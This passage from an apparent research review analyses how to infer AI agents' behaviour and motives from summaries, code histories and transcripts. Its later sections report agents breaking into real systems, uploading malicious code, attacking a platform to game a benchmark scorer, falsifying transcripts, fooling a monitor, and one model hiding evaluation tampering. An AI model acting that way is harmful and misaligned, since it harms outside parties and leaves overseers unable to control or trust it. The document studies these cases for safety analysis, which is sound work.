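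The model-written summaries were often wrong. Of the 35 in the main experiment, 26 stated flatly that the interception was impossible, but a summary's verdict had no clear link to what the Qwen agent did next. With GPT-6.1 Terra, all 20 summaries described the investigation as finished, and none of the runs kept the direction. Under the researchers' method, 14 of 20 did. This is consistent with the summaries' verdict leading the agent to drop the direction, but the whole text changed between the two conditions, so the difference can't be attributed to the verdict alone.

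Some Qwen agents later described the summary's verdict as something they had "confirmed earlier". Someone who read only the later part of such a log would think the agent had reached the verdict itself, when it came from the summariser.

### Why the results differ

How specific the text is probably matters most. One lesson in ExpeL is to refine a search query if it keeps returning unrelated results. This rules out almost nothing that a capable model would otherwise do, so replacing it with symbols does little harm. The stale line given to Jev is more specific because it names an answer, as is the false approval in Chu's experiment, which permits a particular action.

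A summary's influence also depends on what else the agent can consult. Agents on a website can look at the current page, and the compacted coding agent still had its own messages and the program's source code. Chu's successor agents had only the system prompt and the summary, not the user's original request, which probably made the summary more influential than it would be in a deployed agent. Evidence that is available but hard to use may have little effect, as the results for Jev's longer logs suggest.

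A summary's effect also depends on the model's prior, meaning what the model would tend to do without the summary. A model that can already answer a trivia question gains little from a lesson about searching. Jev, however, could not have learned in training which projects an invented person had joined.

Chu also reports that some agents wrote in their summaries that an action needed approval when it did not. In the first set of tasks, replacing those sentences reduced the number of runs in which the successor agent asked for confirmation from 251 to 151 of 256. In a preplanned test on new tasks, the number fell only from 126 to 119 of 148, a difference that chance could easily explain.

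In most of the new cases, the earlier agent had asked for permission to act on the wrong target, been refused and concluded that it needed approval. With that conclusion deleted, the successor still didn't know the right target, so it asked anyway. When Chu added the true permission to the summary, including the target, the successor asked in only 43 of 148 runs. Deleting a sentence may therefore have no effect because the agent lacks a fact, rather than because it ignores its summaries. Chu notes that the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, and a follow-up that controlled when the summary was written did not restore the original effect.

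None of these studies separately varied how specific the summary was, what other evidence the agent had and the model's prior, so this explanation is a guess that fits the results. A researcher could test it directly on the routing task by giving the agent either a vague summary ("try something new when progress stalls") or a specific one ("beam search fails on maps with one-way streets"), with or without the earlier scores in context, on either a standard routing problem or one with invented rules. If the explanation is right, falsifying the summary should change the next program most when the summary is specific, the scores are missing and the rules are unfamiliar.

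## Code trajectories: what successive versions show

The next program an agent writes after a summary is a good place to look for the summary's effect, because a scaffold can save every version. These versions, with their differences and scores, form the code trajectory. Anyone with the files can rerun an old version, or change one line and see what happens, so claims about what a program does can be fully tested by experiment. The code does not record why the agent wrote it, although studies of version histories often draw conclusions about the agent's reasons.

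### Comparing two versions

The simplest comparison is a text difference, which lists the lines that an edit added and removed. A syntax-tree comparison first parses each program into its nested operations, so it can ignore layout, comments and names. Strategy labels sort versions by method, such as greedy or beam search, and scores compare results. These measures can disagree about the same edit:

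| Edit to the routing program | Text difference | Syntax tree | Strategy label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename every variable | Large | No change, ignoring names | Same | Same |
| Cut the number of routes kept from 5 to 1 | One character | One number | Probably still "beam search" | Probably worse |
| Replace greedy search with beam search | Large | Large | Changes | Could go either way |

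The second edit is easy to miss because it changes only one character and the function is still called "beam_search". But beam search that keeps only one partial route is greedy search, so the edit undoes the agent's switch to beam search.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could predict the behaviour of 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the code alone. They replaced names in the code with meaningless strings, which changes much of the text but none of the behaviour. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and the researchers ran the programs to check. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when only the class names were hidden and 84% when all the names were. Reading the code is therefore a fair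 substitute for running it, but running these programs takes almost no computation. The models did worse on programs that make random choices, which a researcher would have to run many times.

Behaviour can also be compared directly, by giving two programs the same situations and measuring how far apart their choices are. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, use the average

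D = (1/T) × Σ d(aₜ, bₜ),

where aₜ and bₜ are the two programs' actions in situation t, and d runs from 0 for identical actions to 1. In poker, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small difference and folding as a large one. The average covers only the situations in the test games. Two programs can have a distance of zero and still differ in a situation that never came up, like the maze agents before anyone moved the pill.

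### What the program does and why the agent wrote it

Suppose version 7 of the routing program contains a rule against left turns. A researcher can test whether the rule shortens the routes by deleting it and running both versions on the same maps. If the program has no randomness, or the researcher reuses its random seed, the deleted rule is the only difference between the runs. The researcher can then determine what a single run would have produced without the rule, whereas the same kind of question about a single run of the agent has no definite answer. The test requires the program's inputs and the versions of any libraries it uses, but nothing from inside the model.

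Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner study a setting where this matters more, because the programs react to each other's code. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the opponent's source code before it chooses its moves. Agents based on Kimi K2 first described a strategy in ordinary language and then wrote it in Python. They did this ten times per match and could read the opponent's previous program before each rewrite.

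If one of these programs seems to cooperate because it found a certain line in the opponent's code, a researcher can delete that line and run the game again. If the program now defects, it was cooperating because of that line. This test shows what the program responds to, but not whether the agent that wrote it wanted to encourage cooperation, expected to be punished for defecting, or copied a familiar strategy. The description written beforehand might include the reason, but it is a strategy summary and can be wrong in the same ways as any other.

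Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner knew part of the reason for their agents' strategies because they had set the agents' objectives. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the last group wrote programs with feints, and the researchers can attribute such differences between groups to the prompt. Inferring the objective from a single program is much less reliable. Agents in the non-deceptive group relied heavily on countermeasures, but the plain payoff-maximisers wrote defensive code too, so a defence against exploitation doesn't identify the objective behind it. Scores would not help much either, because the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents.

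*RevengeBench* gives some idea of how much it helps to have the source code. Its 75 targets are programs that language models wrote for the CodeClash tournaments, and other models had to reconstruct them from their moves. The solvers could also write opponents designed to provoke revealing moves. GPT-5 did best, closing 72% of the distance between a simple starter program and the target, while the weakest of the twelve models closed 34%. Writing test opponents helped GPT-5 only slightly, reducing its average distance from 0.16 to 0.15. Researchers who have the saved file can skip this reconstruction, but they must still study the agent that wrote it as the solvers studied the programs, by observing its behaviour and running a limited set of experiments.

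### How often agents change strategy

Over a whole run, versions can show whether an agent ever tries a different approach. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), Lim, Huang and colleagues analysed 1,338 runs in which agents had ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model by further training. They define a strategy as three choices:

- the training algorithm, such as supervised fine-tuning (learning from example answers) or reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for the model's own answers)
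- the data source, which is curated, generated by the model or mixed
- the training stages, such as fine-tuning alone or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

The strategy has changed if any of the three differs between one training experiment and the next. New learning rates, bug fixes and reformatted data change only how the strategy is executed. An experiment counts only if a command started updating the model, which excludes scripts that the agent wrote but never ran.

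By this definition, agents changed strategy in 74 of 3,557 adjacent pairs of experiments, or 2.1%. The algorithm changed in 35 pairs, the data source in 38 and the stages in one. The count probably misses some changes, though including them is unlikely to make strategy changes common. Rules and a language model could identify the data source in only 1,801 of 4,344 supervised experiments. These experiments form 1,401 pairs, and if all 38 data changes fall in those pairs, the rate for data is 2.7% instead of the published 1.1%. Swapping one curated dataset for a completely different one does not count as a change. The researchers also skipped experiments whose algorithm they could not recognise, so an agent that switched during one of these and then switched back would appear never to have switched.

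In runs where the first strategy was identifiable, Claude Code began with full fine-tuning 72% of the time. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, began 90% of the time with a method that trains only a small part of the model or an add-on to it. The difference had the same direction for all 28 combinations of benchmark and base model, so the first choice depends more on the agent than on the task.

Lim and colleagues call this "lock-in", a term that suggests the agents should have switched. The logs alone can't show that, because an agent that happened to start with the best method would have no reason to leave it. The few recorded switches had mixed results. One raised a model's win rate on a writing benchmark from about 8% to 16.7%, and another lowered an outside measure of quality from 0.539 to 0.478.

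### What the added experiments showed

To find out what would make an agent switch, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on three benchmarks, GSM8K (school maths), HumanEval (short programs) and AIME 2025 (30 competition maths problems). They gave the agent a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that evaluated its models and made suggestions. The agent's trained models closed 48.6% of the gap in average score between the untrained model and its developer's own trained version without these aids, and 75.1% with them.

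The agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. These counts come from one run per benchmark and count repeated advice each time. Eleven of the 21 strategy suggestions were to try reinforcement learning on HumanEval, and three were to add a fine-tuning warm-up on AIME. The agent may have been right to reject the warm-up. In separate runs on AIME, a human reviewer approved a plan that included one, but the agent dropped it after finding that the base model could already produce the required format.

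In the HumanEval run, the agent wrote scripts for reinforcement learning but launched only fine-tuning, which it ran 14 times. The saved scripts show that it could at least draft the alternative, but not why the agent never launched them. It may have doubted that the scripts would work, thought they would take too long, or lost track of them.

The researchers then took one finished run per benchmark and continued it from a saved checkpoint in two other ways. In one continuation, they asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without suggesting another. In the other, they told it to switch to a named method based on reinforcement learning. All the continuations had the same time left.

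| Continuation | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Instruction to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Instruction to switch to a named method | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

Unlike the logs, the forks show that a result up to 17.44 points better was reachable from these checkpoints, and that the agent could carry out the method that reached it. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because each figure comes from a single continuation. On HumanEval, the original run and the fork told to reconsider both stayed with fine-tuning but finished 20 points apart, which is more than the largest gain from switching. The GSM8K run was also unusually weak. Three other runs with the same aids and no human instruction averaged 77.3%, so switching improved the run but did not bring it up to the usual level.

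### Does the agent lack "the decision"?

Lim and colleagues conclude that the agent's missing step is deciding to reopen a strategy and try another. This explanation comes close to restating that the agent did not switch. It also goes beyond what the forks show, because the successful instruction told the agent both to switch and which method to use. The people who chose that method and when to introduce it already knew how the original run had ended.

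An agent might be willing to switch but doubt that reinforcement learning would work in the time left. It would then keep fine-tuning when left alone or asked to reconsider, and switch only when told to, as this agent did. One more fork, in which the agent had to change its training algorithm but could choose the new one, would help separate the explanations. A good choice would mean that the decision to switch was what had been missing, while a bad one would mean that the problem lay at least partly in how the agent judges the alternatives.

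The evaluator repeatedly suggested reinforcement learning on HumanEval, and the agent's refusal also needs explaining. Perhaps the agent treats a colleague's suggestion as optional and a user's instruction as binding. Giving it the same sentence once as a colleague's suggestion and once as a user's instruction would test this. The abandoned warm-up is also evidence against a general inability to decide, because dropping a training stage from an approved plan is a strategic choice under the paper's definition. The agent made that choice before training began, so it could not be included in the count of adjacent experiments.

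These experiments provide little evidence about the newest models. The researchers first tried Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but excluded them because their results varied too much between runs or because the models contaminated the experiment, for example by training on the test data.

### Human and agent histories side by side

A switch rate of 2.1% is hard to judge without knowing how often people switch. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects 4,465 human version histories from 134 competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. It compares 430 of these histories, from seven competitions, with agent runs on the same seven. The agents were Codex, which edits a single working copy of its program, and MLEvolve, which searches a tree of alternative programs. Both used GPT-5.4 mini.

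Each step from one version to the next has labels for the action, its intent, the size of the edit and the effect on the score. In one expert's history, the edit after the best version lengthened training, and the error rose from 0.4989 to 0.5062. Its intent is still labeled "optimization", because that label describes what the edit appears designed to do.

Yan and colleagues warn that such labels "are not observations of what a developer was thinking", and use them only at a coarse level. People who checked 100 steps by hand agreed with 81% of the labels, but they presumably also had to infer intent from the code. To support their claim that agents rarely diagnose problems, the researchers therefore added a measure that needs no intent label, the share of steps that explicitly fix an error. It was 11.1% for humans and 1.5% for Codex.

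The researchers define a pivot as an edit that changes the underlying model, the way the data is represented, the training objective or the validation method. People pivoted in 25% of steps, Codex in 9% and MLEvolve in 58%. Codex's figure depends heavily on how one combines its ten runs. Pooling all of their steps gives 2.8%, but two runs with only seven or eight steps each have rates of around 60%. The rates also depend on the rule for what counts as a version, which reduced 1,290 saved states to 16 versions in one Codex run.

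The histories also suggest that people sometimes go back to old ideas and that agents almost never do. A version counts as a return if it is more similar to an earlier version than to the one just before it, with something different in between. Among the stronger human competitors, 9% of eligible versions were returns, compared with one of 658 for Codex and none of 344 for MLEvolve. Yan and colleagues conclude that the agents lack memory of their earlier work.

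For MLEvolve, at least some of this result may come from how the researchers analyzed its search tree. They cut the tree into separate paths, each running from the first program to a final one. When MLEvolve goes back to an old program and develops it differently, it starts a new branch there. The path through that branch leaves out whatever MLEvolve tried in the meantime, so it shows no return. The explanation is more plausible for Codex, because Codex keeps no history of branches. But the people worked over weeks and the agents for twelve hours, so the people may have had more chances to return. Giving Codex a searchable archive of its old versions would test that explanation.

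In their one experiment, the researchers gave Codex about a thousand tokens of advice based on human practice and repeated a reminder every 30 minutes. The advice clearly changed the code. When Codex worked on ensembles (combinations of several models), it had mostly adjusted the models' weights, and these edits became about a fifth as common. Scores improved in five of the seven competitions, but two of the largest gains were over runs that had barely worked, including one that scored 0.545 where guessing scores 0.5.

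A control condition kept the reminders but removed the advice. The paper reports that the control scored no better than the baseline in any competition, but its results show the control ahead in three, by 0.017 to 0.038, when repeated runs differed by only about 0.01. The reminders alone may therefore have helped a little, though far less than the full advice did in most of the competitions that improved.

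The advice also told the agent to rotate between validation, features, models and ensembles, but the agent changed its main type of work in only 2.2% of steps, compared with 7.1% without the advice and 13–14% for people. An instruction can thus change which edits an agent makes without making it work the way people do.

### A record of hypotheses and tests

An agent's history can look much more like deliberate research than these do. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), Smith, an independent researcher, had agents based on GLM-4.7 write a program to find DNA motifs, the short patterns where particular proteins bind. In each round the agent wrote a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, changed the code, tested it and compared the result with the prediction. The resulting program scored 0.842, against 0.803 for the established tool STREME, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of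 about 64 versions that reached full testing, 17 improved on the best earlier version. Smith at first took this as a distinctive sign of reasoning from hypotheses.

Any search that keeps its best result will produce a rising record. If an agent makes 15 independent attempts and learns nothing, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third 1 in 3, and so on. The expected number of records is

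1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15 ≈ 3.3,

so the history will typically show a first score and two or three improvements, each with a hypothesis beside it if the scaffold demands one.

Smith tested the loop in a preregistered experiment. Smith ran ten variants of the loop, most with some of the scientific steps removed, ten times each, with 15 rounds per run. Smith compared the results with the best of 15 independent attempts by the same model, each starting without any history.

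| Set-up | Average best score after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Loop with a minimal prompt | 0.890 |
| Loop without comparing predictions with results | 0.854 |
| Loop with none of the scientific steps | 0.846 |
| Independent attempts | 0.846 |
| Loop with all the scientific steps | 0.794 |

Smith collected two sets of independent attempts with different prompts, and both gave the same average to three decimal places. Seven of the ten loops failed to beat the set that used the plainer prompt. The full loop did clearly worse than both sets and used about 111 million tokens per run, compared with about 15 million for 15 independent attempts. Only the minimal loop clearly beat both sets. Its prompt contained the problem, the way to test a program, the starting program and the last attempt.

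This undermines the record's account of what caused the improvements. If the hypotheses and comparisons had produced them, removing those steps should have lowered the scores. Smith had registered that prediction, and abandoned the planned tests when the results were the opposite. With ten runs per variant, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 between two loops, so it can't show which individual steps do harm. But the gap between the full loop and the minimal one is nearly 0.1, which is large enough to trust.

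The agents' predictions are further evidence against the story. Depending on the variant, results fell within the agent's predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and this rate did not improve during a run. An agent that was learning how its changes affected the score should have become better at predicting it.

One possible explanation is that the agent tends to stay with its first idea. In the full loop, a run's first score and best score correlated at 0.89, so runs that began badly mostly ended badly. Independent attempts each start fresh.

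Two of the experiment's supposedly independent attempts submitted exact copies of another run's winning program after a data leak let them read the study's leaderboard. From the program files alone, the copies would have looked like two more discoveries of the same solution. Smith caught the copying and deleted every attempt from the affected period.

### What the ablation leaves open

The experiment does not establish Smith's further claim that the agents draw on what the model already contains instead of using such a process to build up a new understanding of a problem. Each independent attempt used about a million tokens, which is enough to form an idea, test it and revise it. The experiment therefore compares carrying a written history forward with starting again, and the agents could reason in both cases.

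Smith's original search doesn't look like repeated sampling either. By the arithmetic above, 64 independent attempts would set about five records, but the agent reported 17 improvements. Building on saved code probably helped, although an agent could do that by trying small edits and keeping the ones that scored better, regardless of what it wrote about them.

The minimal loop's advantage may come from its prompt rather than from iteration, because Smith never collected independent attempts with the minimal prompt. The advantage also disappeared on a separate test with real genomic data, where the best program from the minimal loop scored 0.874 and the best of 197 independent attempts scored 0.876. The full loop's best program scored 0.877, so its disadvantage disappeared as well. Scores in the main experiment came from 15 synthetic datasets, which agents could overfit. In one run, the real-data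 score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the agent raised the synthetic score.

The claim about mining is also hard to refute, because Smith estimates what the model "already contains" from the best independent attempt. If a search produces a better program, a sceptic can always reply that more attempts would have found it. One program from a related search scored 0.882, beating all 197 attempts, but two repeats of that search reached only 0.805 and 0.702. All of these results come from one model and one task.

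Removing the scientific steps from a whole run also shortens the text the agent reads, so the results mix the effect of the hypotheses with the effect of context length. A more direct test would replace one hypothesis in the saved history with a false one of the same length and check whether the agent's next program was based on it.

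## Inferring motives from transcripts

When an agent has done damage, it matters more whether its written reasons are the real ones, because the remedy depends on why it acted. An agent that attacked a company by mistake needs a clearer test environment, whereas one that didn't care whom it harmed needs different training. In 2026, three teams trying to explain surprising behaviour could read the models' raw chains of thought, but they still had to decide how much of the reasoning to believe.

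### Claude's belief that it was in a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each model had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional company's network. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

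Over the transcript's almost 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. At one point it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it wrote that attacking the real PyPI would not be okay, and then that it was fairly confident this internet was simulated. The July account largely accepted such statements and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise.

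At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed motivated reasoning as a preliminary finding, but left open whether the models had known they were on the real internet. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) conceded that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now named two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (continuing a task even when this could cause harm).

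To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the system was real, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of a simulation and did not address the question for the rest. This gap probably exaggerates the model's bias, because the copies had to judge whether each output was real and had not read the prompt, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

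Replays from just before the model committed to the upload are better evidence. When Anthropic added signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as it had before. Adding one line that explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica stopped the original upload in every replay, though in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

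This counts against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it believed the target was simulated, doubt should have made it go ahead less often. But it went ahead just as often when it admitted that the target might be real, and stopped only when the text ruled out a simulation.

It is fair to call that pattern reckless, but it may have more than one cause. The model may have weighed the possible harm and accepted it, or it may just tend to continue whatever is already in its context. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the task's scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since.

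Questioning the model was less informative, because its answers depended on how Anthropic asked. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. It admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with people, but the offer of privacy may have prompted it to confess something.

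Anthropic nevertheless says it trusts replays less than chains of thought and follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience interpreting those. That ranking is odd after this case, because much of the evidence that overturned the first account came from replays.

### Three models, three patterns of response

Two other models were involved in the incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. An internal research model lost contact with its target, decided that it was on a sealed replica of the internet and broke into a neighbouring system. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had nearly the same name as the fictional one. Small changes to the transcripts had quite different effects on the three models:

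| Model | What Anthropic changed | Effect in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real | Actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the host was real | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
| Research model | Made the real company look fictitious | Stopping fell from 5.5% to 0% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | Stopping rose to 100% |
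| Opus 4.7 | Added a record of a long-established business | Actions against the target went from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Actions against the target fell to 23% |

The research model's original transcript suggests restraint that the model seldom shows. In that run, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point. The lack of a way to end a broken task without penalty also seems to have contributed to the attack. When Anthropic changed the instructions to allow this, the model quit in every replay within four turns of losing its original target.

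Permission seems to have mattered more to Opus 4.7 than whether the target was real. It claimed to be authorised in 75% of its answers, but when asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it was not authorised. The concession is not much better evidence than the original answer, because the follow-up strongly hinted at the right reply.

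The best-supported claims are mostly about behaviour and how it responds to inputs. Mythos 5 attacked real systems and was deterred by an explicit statement that they were real, but not by ambiguous signs. It remains unclear whether the model secretly knew the systems were real. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and considers its readings of the model's activations inconclusive.

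The written reasoning also misled an automated monitor. Anthropic ran an existing monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Someone judging whether an action was harmful may therefore do better to look at the action before reading the agent's explanation.

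Good behaviour can be just as hard to explain, because the same transcript could result from improved training or from the model recognising that it is being evaluated. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about which of the two explanations accounts for newer models behaving better.

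### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Also in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board the agents had set up. OpenAI chose the dates to investigate and could redact non-public information.

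The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and many had tasks that they could not solve in the intended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Stealing the answers would have been a more obvious motive.

The agents worked out within hours how to produce the right answer to any task, but they kept looking for ways to cheat for days. Their chains of thought show that they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting what they had. A reader who knew only their actions and the real scoring rules would struggle to understand why they bothered with Hugging Face at all.

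The evidence for ranking the agents' motives is weaker. An AI model labelled the motives that 100 agents stated in their reasoning when they joined the attack. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping peers. At least 86 agents therefore had both of the first two labels. The model judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

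METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's transcript to see how it was scored. The researchers also had no time to check the labels in detail. All 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, when hundreds of others were already discussing the attack, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents who started it.

The risks the agents took are better evidence of a wish to help one another. Some ran experiments that could end their own runs, purely to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this unless it thought it had already failed. Some did think they had failed, including one that wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero". Others agreed only after other agents pressured them, and one researcher noted that the agents' training had included cooperation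 in certain cases.

The transcripts are most convincing as evidence that the agents did not mistake the attack for part of their task. Many wrote that it was out of scope. One acknowledged this but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. These statements are hard to dismiss as excuses because they make the behaviour look worse.

No experiment tested the inferred motive. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so the investigators could not question it or replay its decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5%, was available, but replaying its decisions would not have shown what the internal model would do.

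The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read themselves. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change an innocuous description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it was misleading them. Its bias toward the agent's point of view probably distorts judgements about motive more than counts of who attacked what.

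The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts, so a logged action or result in those files needs independent confirmation before anyone infers a motive from it.

METR's description of the attack as "primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer is therefore a plausible hypothesis that has not been causally tested. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, makes a safer claim in a summary with the same title, writing that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason in the agents' chains of thought.

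### Why Kimi K2.5 warned investors

Aditya and Gerson could run far more experiments because they studied open-weight models in invented scenarios. In one scenario from 2026, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to surveil ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email, which Aditya and Gerson call whistleblowing. It never added one when the review contained nothing troubling.

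The records included the model's chain of thought and, in one version, a note justifying each change to the email. Another model labelled the reasons in these notes. In the runs with whistleblowing, protection of investors appeared in 100% of cases, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. Going by the notes, one would say that the model cared most about investors and the law. The researchers then changed the scenario:

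| Change | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Company monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No sentence saying that the workflow is automated | 51% |
| Review says that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Review says that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Prompt says that disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| Several of the main factors removed together | 3% |

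Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, although ethics was the least cited of the three reasons. The notes could still be accurate, because how often a model mentions a reason doesn't measure how much that reason affects its choice. For example, a model may routinely mention investors in every email to investors. When the researchers had the model rank its motives, it usually put human rights first, which agrees with the experiment. The motives the model reports evidently depend a good deal on the format of the question.

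The claim that ethics was the largest driver also depends on which changes one compares. With the surveillance material left in place, the rate was 88% when the email went to the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Switching from investors to landlords lowered the rate by 54 points, while removing the ethical content lowered it by 30. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model mainly warns people who have money at stake, and that a purely ethical objection would have produced more similar rates across recipients.

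It is also hard to change only one consideration at a time. Monitoring vehicles is less objectionable than monitoring a persecuted minority, but it also carries less legal risk and is less likely to embarrass investors. Some of the 30-point drop may come from these other differences. Aditya and Gerson raise this problem themselves, asking how a researcher can know what an altered scenario changed.

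Some influences showed up only when others were removed. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate from 65% to 59% in the original scenario, a difference that could be chance. In a version without several other concerns, including the suggestion that the company had misled investors, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. A researcher who tested the country only in the original scenario might have concluded it was irrelevant.

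The study therefore supports causal claims about how the input affects one model's behavior in one scenario. Kimi K2.5 becomes more likely to add a warning when the content is about surveillance of people or when the recipient has money at stake. DeepSeek v3.2 never blew the whistle in the same scenario, so neither result describes language models in general.

### Can a pattern of responses be a motive?

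These experiments suggest a definition of motive that doesn't rely on what an agent says about itself. An agent has a motive M for an action A if changing its situation alters how often it does A in the way that M predicts. It should do A less when A no longer serves M, keep doing A when unrelated things change, and look for another way to achieve M when A is blocked. The evidence is the probability of A under each changed condition c, written P(A | do(c)).

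For the Hugging Face attack, three possible motives predict different patterns:

| Change | Wants to understand the scorer | Wants solutions | Follows its peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent learns exactly how scoring works | Stops attacking | Continues | Continues |
| Agent learns that Hugging Face has no solutions | Continues | Stops attacking | Continues |
| Other agents leave Hugging Face alone | Continues | Continues | Stops attacking |

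An agent with mixed motives would fall in between, and the size of each drop would indicate how much each motive contributed. Nobody could run these tests on the main model, but they would have turned METR's hypothesis into a causal finding.

A model's search for another route helps separate its motives from its opportunities. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all of Claude's attacks, but the connection was not a motive. Similarly, Aditya and Gerson treat the automated workflow as making Kimi K2.5 more willing to act on its concerns, not as a concern in itself. When Anthropic made it unmistakable that a target was real, Mythos 5 sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload its package, and the research model always looked for other simulated targets. These searches are good evidence that both models were trying to complete the exercise, whatever they believed about their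 surroundings.

A proposed motive is also more credible if it predicts behaviour in new situations. In another of Aditya and Gerson's scenarios, DeepSeek R1 found a note saying that someone had tampered with an evaluation, and it had to report anything suspicious. It concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier instance of itself, but in only 7.4% when it came from an employee. The researchers attributed the difference to a motive to stay consistent with its past behaviour. The same difference appeared when they changed the reason for the tampering, as their explanation predicts.

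The definition does not separate motives from beliefs, because an agent's responses depend on both. Mythos 5's indifference to signs that its target was real could mean that it accepted the risk of harm or that it did not believe the signs. Its written admissions that the target might be real favour the first reading, but using them means relying on self-reports again. Even a complete set of responses would be consistent with opposite goals unless we assume something about the agent's competence, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies.

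Motives are also hard to identify when an agent has backup reasons. If either the surveillance or the misleading email would be enough to make an agent warn investors, removing just one changes nothing, and under the simplest version of the definition neither counts as a motive. Researchers have to remove reasons in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of reasons.

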